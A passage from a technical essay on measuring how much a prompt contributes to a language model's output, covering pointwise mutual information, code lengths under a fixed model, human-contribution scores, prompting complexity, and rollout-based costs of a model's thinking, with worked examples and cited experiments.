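The hint makes "the" less likely, because "under a pot" has become a natural answer, but it makes the whole answer much more likely.

To find K_M(z|p), we also need the position of the interval. Suppose the tokens before "under" in the fixed order have a total probability of 0.1 given the hint. The section for "under" then runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If the tokens before "the" have a total probability of 0.5, the second section runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the tokens before "pot" have a total probability of 0.1, the third runs from 0.52 to 0.68. If the end marker comes first in the order, the final interval runs from 0.52 to 0.648.

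No three-bit string forces the answer, because the range for 100, from 0.5 to 0.625, starts before the answer's interval, and the range for 101, from 0.625 to 0.75, ends after it. The four-bit string 1001 forces it, because its range, from 0.5625 to 0.625, lies inside the interval. So K_M(z|p) is 4, while -log2 0.128 is 2.97. Without the hint, the answer's probability is 0.002 and -log2 0.002 is 8.97, so K_M(z) is 9 or 10, depending on where the interval falls.

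Putting K_M into Kolmogorov's formula K(z) - K(z|p) gives 5 or 6 bits of shared information between the hint and the answer. If we replace each K_M with the negative logarithm of the probability, the formula becomes

log2 (P_M(z|p) / P_M(z)),

which is 6 bits here. This is the model-relative mutual information between p and z. It always differs from K_M(z) - K_M(z|p) by less than 2 bits, because each of the two substitutions lowers a term by less than 2 bits and the two errors have opposite signs.

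A score of b bits means the prompt makes the output 2^b times as likely. The hint makes "under the pot" 64 times as likely, so sampling answers until this one appears would take about 8 attempts on average with the hint and 500 without it.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, define the same quantity for a specified sequence of tokens and show that it also measures how much a prompt speeds up a systematic search for that sequence. The search tries sequences in order of length divided by probability, and the number of steps it takes to find a given sequence is proportional to that ratio. A prompt with b useful bits multiplies the sequence's probability by 2^b without changing its length, so it divides the number of steps by 2^b. Achille and Soatto point out that 10 useful bits, which may be only a few tokens of prompt, make the search about 1,024 times as fast.

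The formula is usually called pointwise mutual information. Robert Fano used it in information theory in 1961, and Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks popularized it in 1990 as a measure of how strongly two words go together. Suppose 1% of all sentences contain "tea", but 20% of sentences with "kettle" do. The pointwise mutual information between the two words is then log2(0.2/0.01), or about 4.3 bits. Averaging pointwise mutual information over all pairs of outcomes gives Shannon's mutual information.

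### Cost and accuracy

Scoring an output of n tokens requires 2(n+1) probabilities, because each token and the end marker need one with the prompt and one without it. An ordinary language model computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a given text in one pass, so two passes are enough.

If each log-probability is off by at most ρ bits, the score is off by at most 2(n+1)ρ. With 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.01, that is about 20 bits. The error can be this large only if all the individual errors shift the score in the same direction. If they are independent and average zero, the total error would usually be below half a bit.

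Computing K_M exactly is also fast, but it requires the exact probability of every possible token at every step, because the position of an interval depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that come before the chosen one in the token ordering. Companies that offer models over the internet rarely disclose all these probabilities. Computing the log-ratio requires only the probabilities of the tokens that occur.

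Fixing M removes the search that makes K and K^t hard to compute, because M gives each text a single interval, which we find by multiplication. Liu and Pass's candidate one-way function, which runs a random program and outputs the result, shows the difference. If M replaces the universal machine, the function is easy to invert, since the interval of z contains exactly the random numbers that make M print z. (This is no longer true of models that think before they answer, because the probability of an output is then an average over all possible thoughts.)

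### What a fixed machine gives up

However, the score reflects only regularities that M's predictions capture. Like an ordinary compressor, M misses the link between x and x XOR the digits of π unless its predictions reproduce those digits. The score for the encrypted file and its message is also close to zero unless M can break the cipher.

The score also lacks several properties of algorithmic mutual information, including a lower bound near zero. A program can ignore its input by using a constant number of extra bits, so K(z|p) never exceeds K(z) by more than a constant. A language model is not guaranteed to ignore an unhelpful prompt, so the score can be very negative. If the prompt is an instruction to write in French and z is a page of English, the prompt may add several bits to the code length of many of the tokens, and the page could score minus several hundred bits.

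A second difference is that a very short prompt can have a very large score. Under the classical formula, p can't shorten the description of z by more than K(p) bits, up to a constant, since one could describe z by first describing p. But suppose a developer trains a model to recite a 100-digit code after one particular word, and to predict random digits in every other context. The code takes about 332 bits to encode without the word, or 3.3 bits per digit, and almost none with it, so that single word has a score of about 332 bits. Pass compares this to time-bounded complexity, where a short key can decrypt a long message.

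So a high score doesn't always make the total description shorter. Sending both the prompt and the output takes about K_M(p) + K_M(z|p) bits, which is less than K_M(z) only if the prompt's score exceeds its code length, K_M(p). If the hint about the pot takes 20 bits to encode and shortens the answer by 6 bits, the whole message is 14 bits longer.

The score need not be symmetric either. Ordinary pointwise mutual information is symmetric because both directions come from one joint distribution. With a language model, P_M(z|p) and P_M(p|z) come from separate runs and need not be consistent with each other. Suppose M can multiply two ten-digit primes without writing out intermediate steps but can't factor the product. Conditioning on the primes then shortens the code for the twenty-digit product by about 66 bits, but conditioning on the product barely shortens the code for the primes.

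Like gzip's estimate, the score fails the conservation test. If p is a useful hint with its letters reversed, the score is low when M can't read backwards. Reversing the letters again restores the full score but hardly changes I(p:z). This is a fault only if we want the score to estimate I(p:z). A measure of how much the hint helps M should depend on whether M can use the hint.

### The missing invariance theorem

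The proof of the invariance theorem puts an interpreter in front of each program. M's programs are only random numbers and can't contain an interpreter, so the proof doesn't apply to M.

K_M does give an upper bound on K if the shortest program can use the model for free:

K(x|M) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The program on the left consists of an arithmetic decoder, whose length is the constant c, followed by the shortest string that makes the decoder output x. The string needs no end marker, because the decoder can stop reading as soon as the range given by the bits so far lies inside the interval of a single text.

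A bound on K(x) itself must also include the description of M. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, to store. Its own complexity could be smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The resulting bound is useless for a page of text, which takes only about 20,000 bits, and becomes useful only for very large collections. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, encodes mixed text at 2.8 bits per token, while plain storage takes 32.8 bits. At 30 bits saved per token, the total saving exceeds the model's 128 billion bits after about 4.3 billion tokens. It would take even more tokens to save that much over a good file compressor.

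The code length can also include the model's description from the start. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that for Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, minimizing some training objectives of this kind gives optimal compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant. The guarantee holds in the limit as the model's resources grow, so it gives no error bound for a model of fixed size.

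### How much the choice of model matters

Two reference models may disagree by far more than the quantity we want to measure. Yuan and colleagues computed the code lengths that 56 open models give to the same collections of text. Within Alibaba's Qwen2 series, the larger models need far fewer bits per token:

| Model | Mixed text | English PDF files | Chinese educational web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
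| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.674 | 3.686 | 4.184 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.272 | 3.273 | 3.729 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 2.518 | 2.586 | 2.811 |

The smallest and largest models differ by about 1,180 bits in the code length they assign to 1,024 tokens of mixed text, while a decisive hint may provide only 30 bits of information.

Much of this difference cancels because the score subtracts two code lengths under the same model. An irrelevant prompt usually scores near zero with either model. But the difference doesn't cancel when the prompt supplies something that only one of the models already predicts. Suppose z is the name of the capital of Burkina Faso and the prompt contains it. The prompt scores about 10 bits under a small model that gives the name a probability of one in 1,000 without the prompt, but 0.15 bits under a large model that gives it 0.9. Similarly,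 a hint that was essential for a new proof may score almost nothing under a later model whose training data include the proof.

The score also depends on choices that seem minor. A base model only continues text. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, and Yuan and colleagues found that this training makes it worse at predicting plain text. For one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, the loss they report corresponds to about 0.6 extra bits per token. The score also changes with temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly when it is below 1. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 raised the code length under the base model Qwen3-8B from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling, so a text that contains one of them has probability zero and an infinite code length. Pass avoided this in a small experiment by turning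 this filtering off.

Some evidence suggests that good models converge. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how many bits four models need to encode the next character of English web text, given the text before it. With more than about 1,000 characters of context, three of the models have almost the same average code length, even though one has 8 billion parameters and the other two have about a billion. The fourth, which the researchers had trained on less than a hundredth as much data, did somewhat worse.

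This agreement is only weak evidence that models would score a single prompt similarly. Each average covers 30,000 texts, and models with the same average can disagree widely on any one text. The models also disagreed considerably when they had fewer than 100 characters of context, and many questions and answers are that short. The code length per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so the same sentence has a shorter code late in a long document than at its start. Any fixed context, such as a system's standing instructions, is therefore part of the reference model.

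### The share that a person contributed

The first large test of the log-ratio as a measure of credit came from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They divide the score by the code length of the output without the prompt:

human contribution = log2 (P_M(z|p) / P_M(z)) / (-log2 P_M(z)).

For "under the pot", this is 6/8.97, or 67%. The ratio is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if the output is certain given the prompt. It tends to be lower for longer outputs. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer and longer texts from the same titles, the measured contribution fell.

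Their tests used 2,000 texts from each of four sources, which were paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked models to polish the full text, to write a new one from a summary, or to write one from the title alone. For all but the poems, they also asked models to write from a subject of a few words. The measured contribution generally fell in that order, as it should. The order also held when Llama-3 or Mixtral, two open models, scored texts from other models such as GPT-4o, whose own probabilities were not available.

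They then showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of examples, and the measure matched the majority's judgment on 95.93% of them. This figure is less impressive than it looks. The pairs included only examples whose measured contributions differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements involved differences below 0.2, so we don't know how well the measure would do on close cases. The annotators were also instructed to judge the share of the output's information that came from the human input, which is nearly the definition of the measure.

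In real conversations with ChatGPT, requests to edit a text generally scored higher than requests to write one. One editing example scored 92.86% and one writing example 16.14%. The measure counts whatever is in the prompt as human input, whoever wrote it. In the main experiment, that input included summaries GPT-3.5 had written.

Xie and colleagues also estimate the contribution when the prompt is unknown. They assume that any prompt that plausibly led to the text would reduce its average code length per token to below a threshold, which they set at 0.55 for Llama-3 based on real conversations. The smallest possible contribution is then 1 − 0.55/L, where L is the text's average code length per token without a prompt. A text with an L of 1.1 gets 50%, and one with an L of 0.5 gets -10%, which they interpret as little or no human contribution. This estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87%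 of the same pairs. But it depends only on how predictable the text is, so a person who writes in clichés without AI would also get a low score.

### The prompt as the program

In K_M, the prompt is part of the machine and the random number is the program. In *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026), the prompt is the program, and the machine is a fixed model that picks tokens by a deterministic rule, such as taking the most likely one. The prompting complexity of a text is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it. The prompt must be one that a person might plausibly write, which excludes meaningless strings of tokens that happen to work.

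Cosma illustrates the idea with two people who use the same model for email. Alice asks it to expand a few rough notes into a polished message, and Bob replies in the same way. Relative to their shared model, the notes contain the useful information, and the long messages are mostly a convention.

This definition is closer to Kolmogorov's in one respect, because the shortest prompt can describe a pattern directly. Suppose z is a list of the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. A prompt of about ten words might be enough to produce it. Without a prompt, K_M(z) includes the code length of the first few countries, which M must predict before the pattern is clear, and possibly extra length for mistakes M makes later in the order.

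Prompting complexity is computable, because a model accepts only prompts up to some maximum length and one could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential search. Any prompt that works gives an upper bound, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Cosma also defines versions that accept any output close enough to the target, or any output that meets a specification. These are more useful in practice, since people rarely want one exact wording, but the abstract definition gives no faster way to find the shortest prompt. Prompting complexity also has no invariance theorem, so a text that one model produces from a short prompt may need a much longer prompt on another model, or be impossible to obtain.

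### Paying for noise

Any measure of credit based on description length gives a prompt credit for random padding that the output copies. Suppose z is 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, and p contains the same tokens with a request to copy them. Without p, a typical z takes at least about 1,660 bits to encode under any model, because no model can give a high probability to more than a few of the possible strings. With p, it takes almost none, so the prompt gets about 1,660 bits of credit for supplying random tokens.

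Someone can also pad valuable work. Pass imagines that a model proves a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős without any help. Someone then adds a random string to the proof without affecting its validity, declares the longer text to be the product, and supplies the random string as a prompt. The prompt gets nearly full credit for the string, although it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

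Dividing by the total, as Xie and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. If the model's own text takes 1,000 bits, adding the 100 random tokens raises the measured human contribution from 0 to 1,660/2,660, or 62%. Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the measure by separately asking the model to choose rare words and to imitate human writing. Neither request had much effect, but these tests didn't give the model random content to copy.

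Pass argues that the measure works as intended, because it counts the bits needed to describe whatever one declares to be the product. The remedy therefore has to come from the choice of z.

One proposal is to have a language model reword the product while preserving its meaning, then score the prompt on the reworded version. Rewording would probably remove a random string in a comment but should keep a key idea. Pass hasn't tested this and leaves it to future work. It may not help if the noise is part of the meaning. For example, someone could supply fifty random names and dates for the characters in a story, and a faithful rewriter would keep them all.

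A more reliable solution is possible when a computer can check the product. For a proof, z can be just the verdict "accepted" from a proof checker, provided that the proof appears in the model's thinking before it answers. Padding the proof can't change the verdict, so it isn't rewarded. The verdict has probability 1 once the thinking contains a valid proof and 0 before that, so the prompt's value depends only on how much it shortens the thinking.

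## Counting the cost of a model's thinking

Most current language models write a long passage of thinking before they answer. The score log2(P_M(z|p)/P_M(z)), which compares an output's probability with and without a prompt, works badly for such models.

One problem is computing P_M(z), the probability that the model outputs z. The model samples its thinking at random, and the chance of z depends on that thinking, so P_M(z) is an average over every possible train of thought. There are too many to list. We can average over a sample of rollouts instead, but rare rollouts can dominate the true average. Suppose one rollout in 2^20 contains the key idea and makes z nearly certain, while all the others give z a probability of 2^-60. The true average is about 2^-20, but a sample of a thousand rollouts would almost certainly miss the rare kind, and the estimate would be 2^-60, an error of 40 bits.

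The other problem is that a hint can reduce how much thinking a model needs without changing how likely it is to reach the right answer. If a model gives the right answer 99% of the time with or without a hint, the score is zero, even if the model needs 5,000 tokens of thinking without the hint and only 200 with it. Setting the same limit on thinking in both cases doesn't help, because the score would be high with a limit of 200 tokens and zero with a limit of 5,000.

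### A price for each rollout

Pass starts with a single rollout and treats its thinking as coin tosses that the machine has already made. We cut the thinking after t tokens, make the model answer at that point, and compute the code length that it gives to z. We then add the logarithm of κ(t), a declared cost for producing the output with t tokens of thinking. The realized-thought complexity of z is the smallest sum over all cutoffs:

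min over t of [ -log2 P_M(z | the first t tokens of thinking) + log2 κ(t) ].

This is Levin's Kt (program length plus the logarithm of running time) with the language model as the machine. If the rollout has S tokens, only cutoffs from 0 to S matter, because a larger cutoff increases the total without adding any thinking.

For example, suppose the answer and the markers around it take 32 tokens, and each generated token costs one unit. One rollout without a hint might look like this:

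| Thinking kept | Probability of z | Code length | Log of cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 2^-20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 480 tokens | 2^-12 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 2,016 tokens | 1/2 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 8,160 tokens | nearly 1 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

If these are the only cutoffs worth considering, the complexity is 12 bits. Suppose the probability of z reaches 1/2 after 96 tokens in a rollout with the hint. The sum at that cutoff is 1 + 7 = 8 bits. If that is the minimum, the hint lowers the complexity by 4 bits, even though z is nearly certain by the end of both rollouts.

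Under this rule, doubling the cost is exactly as bad as halving the probability. Pass also allows other ways of combining the two, provided that a higher probability never hurts and a higher cost never helps.

The rule also covers models that use tools while they think, such as a search engine or a proof checker. The method doesn't use the probability of the thinking, so we only need to run the tool and include its cost in κ.

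### The median over rollouts

Each rollout gives a different complexity. Pass takes the median over the model's random thinking, once without the prompt and once with it, and defines the value of the prompt as the difference:

value of p for z = median complexity without p - median complexity with p.

The median complexity is the language-model version of pKt, with the random thinking in place of the shared random string. The shortest description of z may differ from one rollout to the next. As with the score without thinking, using the lengths of actual programs instead of code lengths changes the value by at most 2 bits.

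A mean would be a poor summary because a few rollouts can determine it. If 99 rollouts in 100 use 2^12 tokens and one uses 2^40, the mean is about 2^33 tokens, while the median is 2^12. The logarithm of the median is also the median of the logarithms, so we can convert tokens to bits before or after taking the median and get the same result. The order does matter for the mean. In this example, the mean of the logarithms is 12.28 bits, which corresponds to about 5,000 tokens rather than 2^33.

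When z is the verdict "accepted" from a proof checker, a rollout that never reaches a valid proof has infinite complexity, so any chance of failure makes the mean infinite. The median stays finite as long as at least half of the rollouts succeed. The value of the prompt is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the median number of tokens needed to reach an accepted proof without the prompt and the median with it. If the prompt lowers the median from 40,000 to 2,500 tokens, it is worth 4 bits.

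But if fewer than half of the rollouts succeed without the prompt, the median is infinite too, and the value is undefined. This is usual for problems that are hard for the model, where a hint matters most. Pass's definition allows any quantile in place of the median. With the 0.1 quantile, for example, only one rollout in ten has to succeed, but the value then describes the luckiest tenth of the rollouts.

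### How many rollouts are enough

To estimate the value, we run k rollouts with the prompt and k without it, compute the complexity of z in each, and subtract one sample median from the other. Pass proves that, for any ζ between 0 and 1/2, both sample medians lie between the true (1/2 - ζ) and (1/2 + ζ) quantiles with probability at least

1 - 4·exp(-2kζ²).

In the proof, the sample median can fall below the true 0.3 quantile only if at least half of the rollouts land in a region that contains at most 30% of them on average. The Chernoff bound, a standard bound on counts of independent events, limits the probability of this to exp(-2kζ²), with ζ = 0.2 here. The factor of 4 covers errors in both directions on both sides of the comparison.

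With 64 rollouts per side and ζ = 0.2, the bound is 1 - 4·exp(-5.12), or about 97.6%. With ζ = 0.1, 4·exp(-1.28) is about 1.11, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Reaching 95% takes about 220 rollouts per side at ζ = 0.1 and about 880 at ζ = 0.05.

The guarantee is about quantiles, and a small error in quantiles can be a large error in bits. Suppose that without the prompt, 45% of rollouts find a shortcut and take 12 bits, while the other 55% take 30 bits. The true median is 30, but in about a quarter of samples of 64 rollouts, at least half find the shortcut and the sample median is 12. That estimate is off by 18 bits but still satisfies the guarantee, because 12 lies between the 0.3 and 0.7 quantiles. Reporting those two quantiles along with the median would reveal the problem.

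The computation is manageable for short answers, because a transformer can reuse its stored state at each cutoff and process only the answer. With 64 rollouts of 10,000 tokens and a 10-token answer, it processes about 7 million tokens per side. But the method needs the full text of the thinking and the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Complexity* that most closed models expose only part or a summary of their reasoning. Outsiders can therefore value prompts this way for open-weight models, but for most closed models only the company that runs them can.

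### Reading the value as a cost

Suppose we cut a fixed rollout after t tokens and sample answers from that point until one is exactly z. If each attempt uses κ(t) tokens and succeeds with probability g, the expected total is κ(t)/g tokens. The logarithm of this total is the sum that Pass minimizes, so the realized-thought complexity is its value at the best cutoff. In the table above, each attempt at the best cutoff uses 2,048 tokens and succeeds half the time, so reproducing z takes 4,096 = 2^12 tokens on average.

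Because it uses the median, this measure describes typical rollouts. If a prompt is worth b bits for z, reproducing z without the prompt typically takes 2^b times as much compute as reproducing it with the prompt. This applies only to reproducing an output we already have, because the best cutoff is chosen with knowledge of z. Someone looking for z for the first time would not know when to stop the model's thinking.

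The answer also depends on what counts as cost. Models read supplied text in parallel but generate text one token at a time, so Pass weights each generated token more heavily, by default 32 times as much as a token the model reads. One convention counts the thinking as generated again for every attempt, and the other counts it as stored text that the model only has to read again.

Suppose a 100-token question has a 4-token answer, including the end marker, and a 30-token hint cuts the necessary thinking from 300 tokens to 100 without changing the final probability. If we count the cost of generating the thinking, the total falls from 9,860 units to 3,490, and the hint is worth 1.5 bits. If we count only the cost of reading it, the total falls from 529 to 359, and the hint is worth 0.6 bits.

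Token counts are also a poor guide to how much computation an ordinary algorithm needs for a task. Wu and colleagues gave five open models twelve standard algorithmic problems, without tools, and compared the length of their output with the known worst-case running times. The rank correlations ranged from 0.008 to 0.213. One model needed more tokens to sort a list with 50% accuracy than to solve some problems that are much harder in theory, probably because sorting requires a long output with many chances for error. The token count therefore measures how hard z is for this model, and another model might rank the same tasks somewhat differently.

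Hernández-Orallo also combines code length with thinking time, but treats the prompt as the program. The complexity of an output is the minimum, over prompts that produce it, of the prompt's code length plus the logarithm of the total number of tokens used, including thinking tokens. The model runs deterministically, so there is no random thinking to average over. But this definition requires searching for the best prompt, whereas Pass's requires only rollouts.

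### Twelve school problems

Pass tested the median-based value on twelve problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They were the first twelve in a random sample of 100 whose solutions had at least three steps. The model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt was the first step of the reference solution, and z was the correct final number.

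In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third. The answer, the total over the three days, is 1,300. The prompt was the step that calculates the second day's 600 birds.

Pass ran 64 rollouts per problem with the step and 64 without it, placing the step inside the model's thinking as if the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, the step had much less effect when it was placed in the user's message, where the model may have treated it as a claim to check.

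When the score included the thinking the model had to generate, the step had a positive value at all three quantiles that Pass marked (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) in six of the twelve problems. In five of those six, the step made the correct answer less likely when the model had to answer at once, plausibly because a model that has just read an intermediate result tends to repeat it. The step helped in these five problems only because the model then needed less thinking to reach the right answer. A score based only on immediate answers would have rated the step as harmful in all five.

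In several of the six, the value almost vanished when Pass counted only the reading of the thinking, so the step had mostly saved the model work it could have done itself. In others a large advantage remained, which suggests the step had led the model to a state where the right answer was more likely.

In the other six problems, the step hurt, made little difference, or helped at one quantile and hurt at another. A correct step may not help, since the model may not need it or may continue badly from it.

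Pass presents the test as an illustration. It covers only twelve easy problems and one weak model, and Pass sorted the problems into two groups after seeing the results. The guarantee is also weak at the outer quantiles. At the 0.2 quantile with 64 rollouts, the theorem gives 96% confidence only that the estimate lies between the true 0.01 and 0.39 quantiles. Some problems could show a positive value at all three quantiles by chance, because the three estimates come from the same rollouts.

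### Hints for harder problems

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) reports a larger experiment with stronger models and much harder problems, though it did not compute Pass's value. The researchers collected 35 problems from mathematical olympiads held in 2026 and wrote a hint of at most 25 words for each, describing the strategy of a correct proof. As a control, they also gave the models hints from other problems. Each model made three attempts per problem and condition, with up to 200,000 output tokens per attempt. Another model graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medalists who checked 50 of them agreed with its grades on 48.

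| Model | Solved without a hint (of 105) | With another problem's hint | With the right hint | Log-ratio for the right hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 | 1.0 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 | 1.0 bits |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 | 0.3 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 | 0.7 bits |

The last column is the logarithm of the right-hint count divided by the no-hint count. Its values are small partly because each pools all 35 problems, which can hide a large gain on a single problem. For example, a hint could be worth nearly 10 bits on a problem that a model otherwise solves once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5.5 also had little to gain, because it succeeded in 79% of its attempts without a hint. Muse Spark had barely half as many successes with a wrong hint as with none, so a misleading prompt can have a clearly negative value.

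How much a hint helps also depends on the token budget. On a larger set of 57 problems, Opus 4.8 with the right hint solved 113 of 171 attempts within 200,000 tokens and 153 within 1.6 million, so it still had a lot of work to do after learning the strategy. GPT-5.5, also with the hint, went only from 162 to 168 over the same increase. A hint can also help less when it comes late. On 71 attempts that Muse Spark had not solved after 600,000 tokens, a hint at that point led to 17 solutions, compared with 34 when it got the hint at the start.

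Pass's measure lets thinking substitute for a hint, with a penalty for the thinking. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) offers some evidence about when this is possible, using the model's own partial thinking as the hint. Bulut cut off the thinking of two small open models at various points on 89 competition problems, and compared continuing from there with starting again, at the same total number of generated tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, with a median gain of 31 percentage points. But partial thinking mostly saved tokens, since only 1 of the 178 combinations of model and problem showed a large advantage that a fresh start with 4,096 tokens couldn't match.

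On problems the two models didn't solve almost immediately, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%. Within that range, thinking longer can make up for a missing hint for Ministral but not for Gemma.

### Proper time and restarts

Achille and Soatto measure how much computation it takes to find a solution when a checker can recognise one. The length of a successful run is not enough to measure this, because a program can shorten its successful runs by guessing. Suppose a task requires finding an n-bit key by brute force. One program tries all 2^n keys. Another guesses the first k bits at random and tries all 2^(n-k) combinations of the remaining bits. Its successful runs are 2^k times shorter, but only one in 2^k attempts succeeds. The length of a successful run divided by its probability is 2^n for both programs. Achille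 and Soatto call the smallest such ratio, over all runs that reach the goal, the proper time.

Many different runs can solve the same task, so they also define a version that counts all of them. Let F(t) be the probability that a run finds a solution within t steps. If we stop every run after t steps and start again, we need 1/F(t) runs on average, so the total is at most about t/F(t). The search cost is the infimum of this ratio, meaning the lowest value that any cutoff t can reach or approach:

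τ* = inf over t of t/F(t).

For example, suppose a model solves a problem with these probabilities, and other cutoffs do no better:

| Cutoff t, in tokens | F(t) | t/F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |

The best policy is to stop each run at 10,000 tokens, which gives a search cost of 50,000 tokens. Letting each run finish can be far worse. If a run solves the problem in 1,000 steps with probability 99% and otherwise never stops, the expected time without restarts is infinite. Restarting after every 1,000 steps reduces it to about 1,010 steps.

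In practice nobody knows F in advance. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a right answer but take a random amount of time. They showed in 1993 that a fixed schedule of restarts, chosen without knowing F, comes within a logarithmic factor of the best cutoff. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) gives a simple schedule of this kind, with runs of length 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. The length of run n is the largest power of two that divides n.

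The schedule works because it divides its time about evenly among the run lengths. In the first 16 runs, it uses 8 steps each on lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 16 steps on a single run of length 16. For any best cutoff, some length on the list is at least as long but less than twice as long, and that length gets a similar share of the total time. The number of different lengths grows only as the logarithm of the total time, which gives the logarithmic factor.

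That factor can make the schedule slower than not restarting at all, for instance when every run takes the same time. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) describes a later schedule whose expected time is at most a constant times the geometric mean of the original running time, and the geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. According to *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025), solvers for logical formulas and constraint problems use the techniques of Luby and colleagues.

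Restarting uses little memory, unlike a search that keeps many partial runs open, but it only works if the agent can undo its actions. Achille and Soatto note that an agent can do this when checking proofs or testing code in a sandbox, but not when its actions have irreversible effects.

Whether a language model should restart an unfinished attempt also depends on the model. Hasan and colleagues compared using the next 200,000 tokens to continue the attempt with using them for a new one. For Muse Spark, always continuing produced on average 9.7 fewer solutions per decision point than making the better choice for each problem, and always restarting produced 0.6 fewer. For Opus 4.8, continuing was better, falling short of the best choices by 2.2 solutions, while restarting fell short by 3.1.

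### Speed-up as mutual information

Let h be a particular run that solves a task, such as a chain of thought, with length T and code length L(h). The proper time for finding h is T·2^L(h). If the model sees some data D, through training or in its prompt, the code length changes to L(h|D) but T stays the same, so

log2 speed-up = L(h) - L(h|D).

The right-hand side is the model-relative mutual information between D and h. This is Achille and Soatto's theorem that information is speed. Given the definition of proper time, the proof is just this line of algebra, so the theorem's significance depends on proper time being the right measure of search effort. The systematic search they use to value prompts supports this measure, because it finds h in time proportional to the proper time.

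If we replace the model with an ideal one that gives every h a code length of K(h), the speed-up becomes the algorithmic mutual information I(h:D), up to small terms. Achille and Soatto state the theorem in this form in their introduction and call I(h:D) the maximum speed-up. But a real model's speed-up can exceed I(h:D), because a weak model can predict less without the data than an ideal one and so can gain more from it. Suppose h contains the first 1,000 digits of π, and a model that can't predict most of them on its own can copy them from D. The model saves up to about 3,300 bits, but I(h:D) is much smaller, because a short program can print the digits without D.

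Suppose that past solutions and the new one are independent samples from the same process q. The past solutions can then help only by revealing q, so the ideal measure, I(h:D), is at most about K(q), the length of the shortest description of q. If q were simple, more data would soon stop helping. Achille and Soatto argue that human text is different. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of n tokens keeps growing in proportion to n^β, and they cite an estimate of β of about 0.8 for natural language.

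### The price of rare luck

One could define the value of a prompt as the logarithm of the search cost without it divided by the search cost with it, which would work even when the median is infinite. Suppose one rollout in a billion finds a proof within 1,000 tokens and the rest never do. The search cost is 10^12 tokens, or about 40 bits. If a hint makes success a million times as likely, the search cost falls to 10^6 tokens, and the hint is worth about 20 bits. Pass's median-based value is undefined here, because the median is infinite with and without the hint.

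But the search cost is very hard to estimate. With 64 rollouts, we can't tell a success rate of one in a billion from one in a trillion, or from zero. At one in a billion, we would need about a billion rollouts to see one success, which takes as much compute as solving the problem by repeated sampling. If success depends on guessing n bits, the number of rollouts grows as 2^n. Pass rejects the search cost for this reason and fixes the quantile in advance, since a few hundred rollouts are enough to locate a median.

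When a checker decides success and κ counts the same steps as t, we can calculate the search cost from Pass's complexity. Suppose a fraction δ of rollouts succeed within q steps. If we stop every rollout after q steps, we need 1/δ attempts on average to get a success, which adds log2(1/δ) bits to log2 q. Adding log2(1/δ) to Pass's complexity at each quantile δ and taking the lowest total gives exactly the logarithm of the search cost. In the table of cutoffs above, the totals are 16.6 bits at δ = 0.01, 15.6 at 0.2 and 17.6 at 0.5. The lowest is 15.6, the logarithm of 50,000.

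The logarithm of the search cost is at most one bit above Pass's median complexity, because the penalty for rarity is one bit at the median. It can be far below the median complexity if a small fraction of rollouts is much faster than the typical one.

Pass also describes a compromise, minimizing over a fixed list of quantiles such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The estimation theorem applies to each quantile on the list, so the result has a guarantee. It can still be arbitrarily far from the true search cost, because it ignores anything rarer than the last entry. The rarer quantiles on the list also take many more rollouts to estimate. To locate the 1/32 quantile between 1/64 and 3/64 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 9,000 rollouts per side, compared with 220 to locate the median within 0.1.

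## Estimating from many samples

Rollouts measure how much a prompt helps with one particular output. Often we want to measure something broader, such as how much translations in general share with their originals, and we have thousands of pairs to estimate it from. Shannon mutual information, I(X;Y), is then a natural substitute for I(x:y), because the two agree on average when the pairs come from a simple source. Shannon mutual information is also hard to estimate, but because it takes many samples rather than a search for short programs.

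### From single pairs to averages

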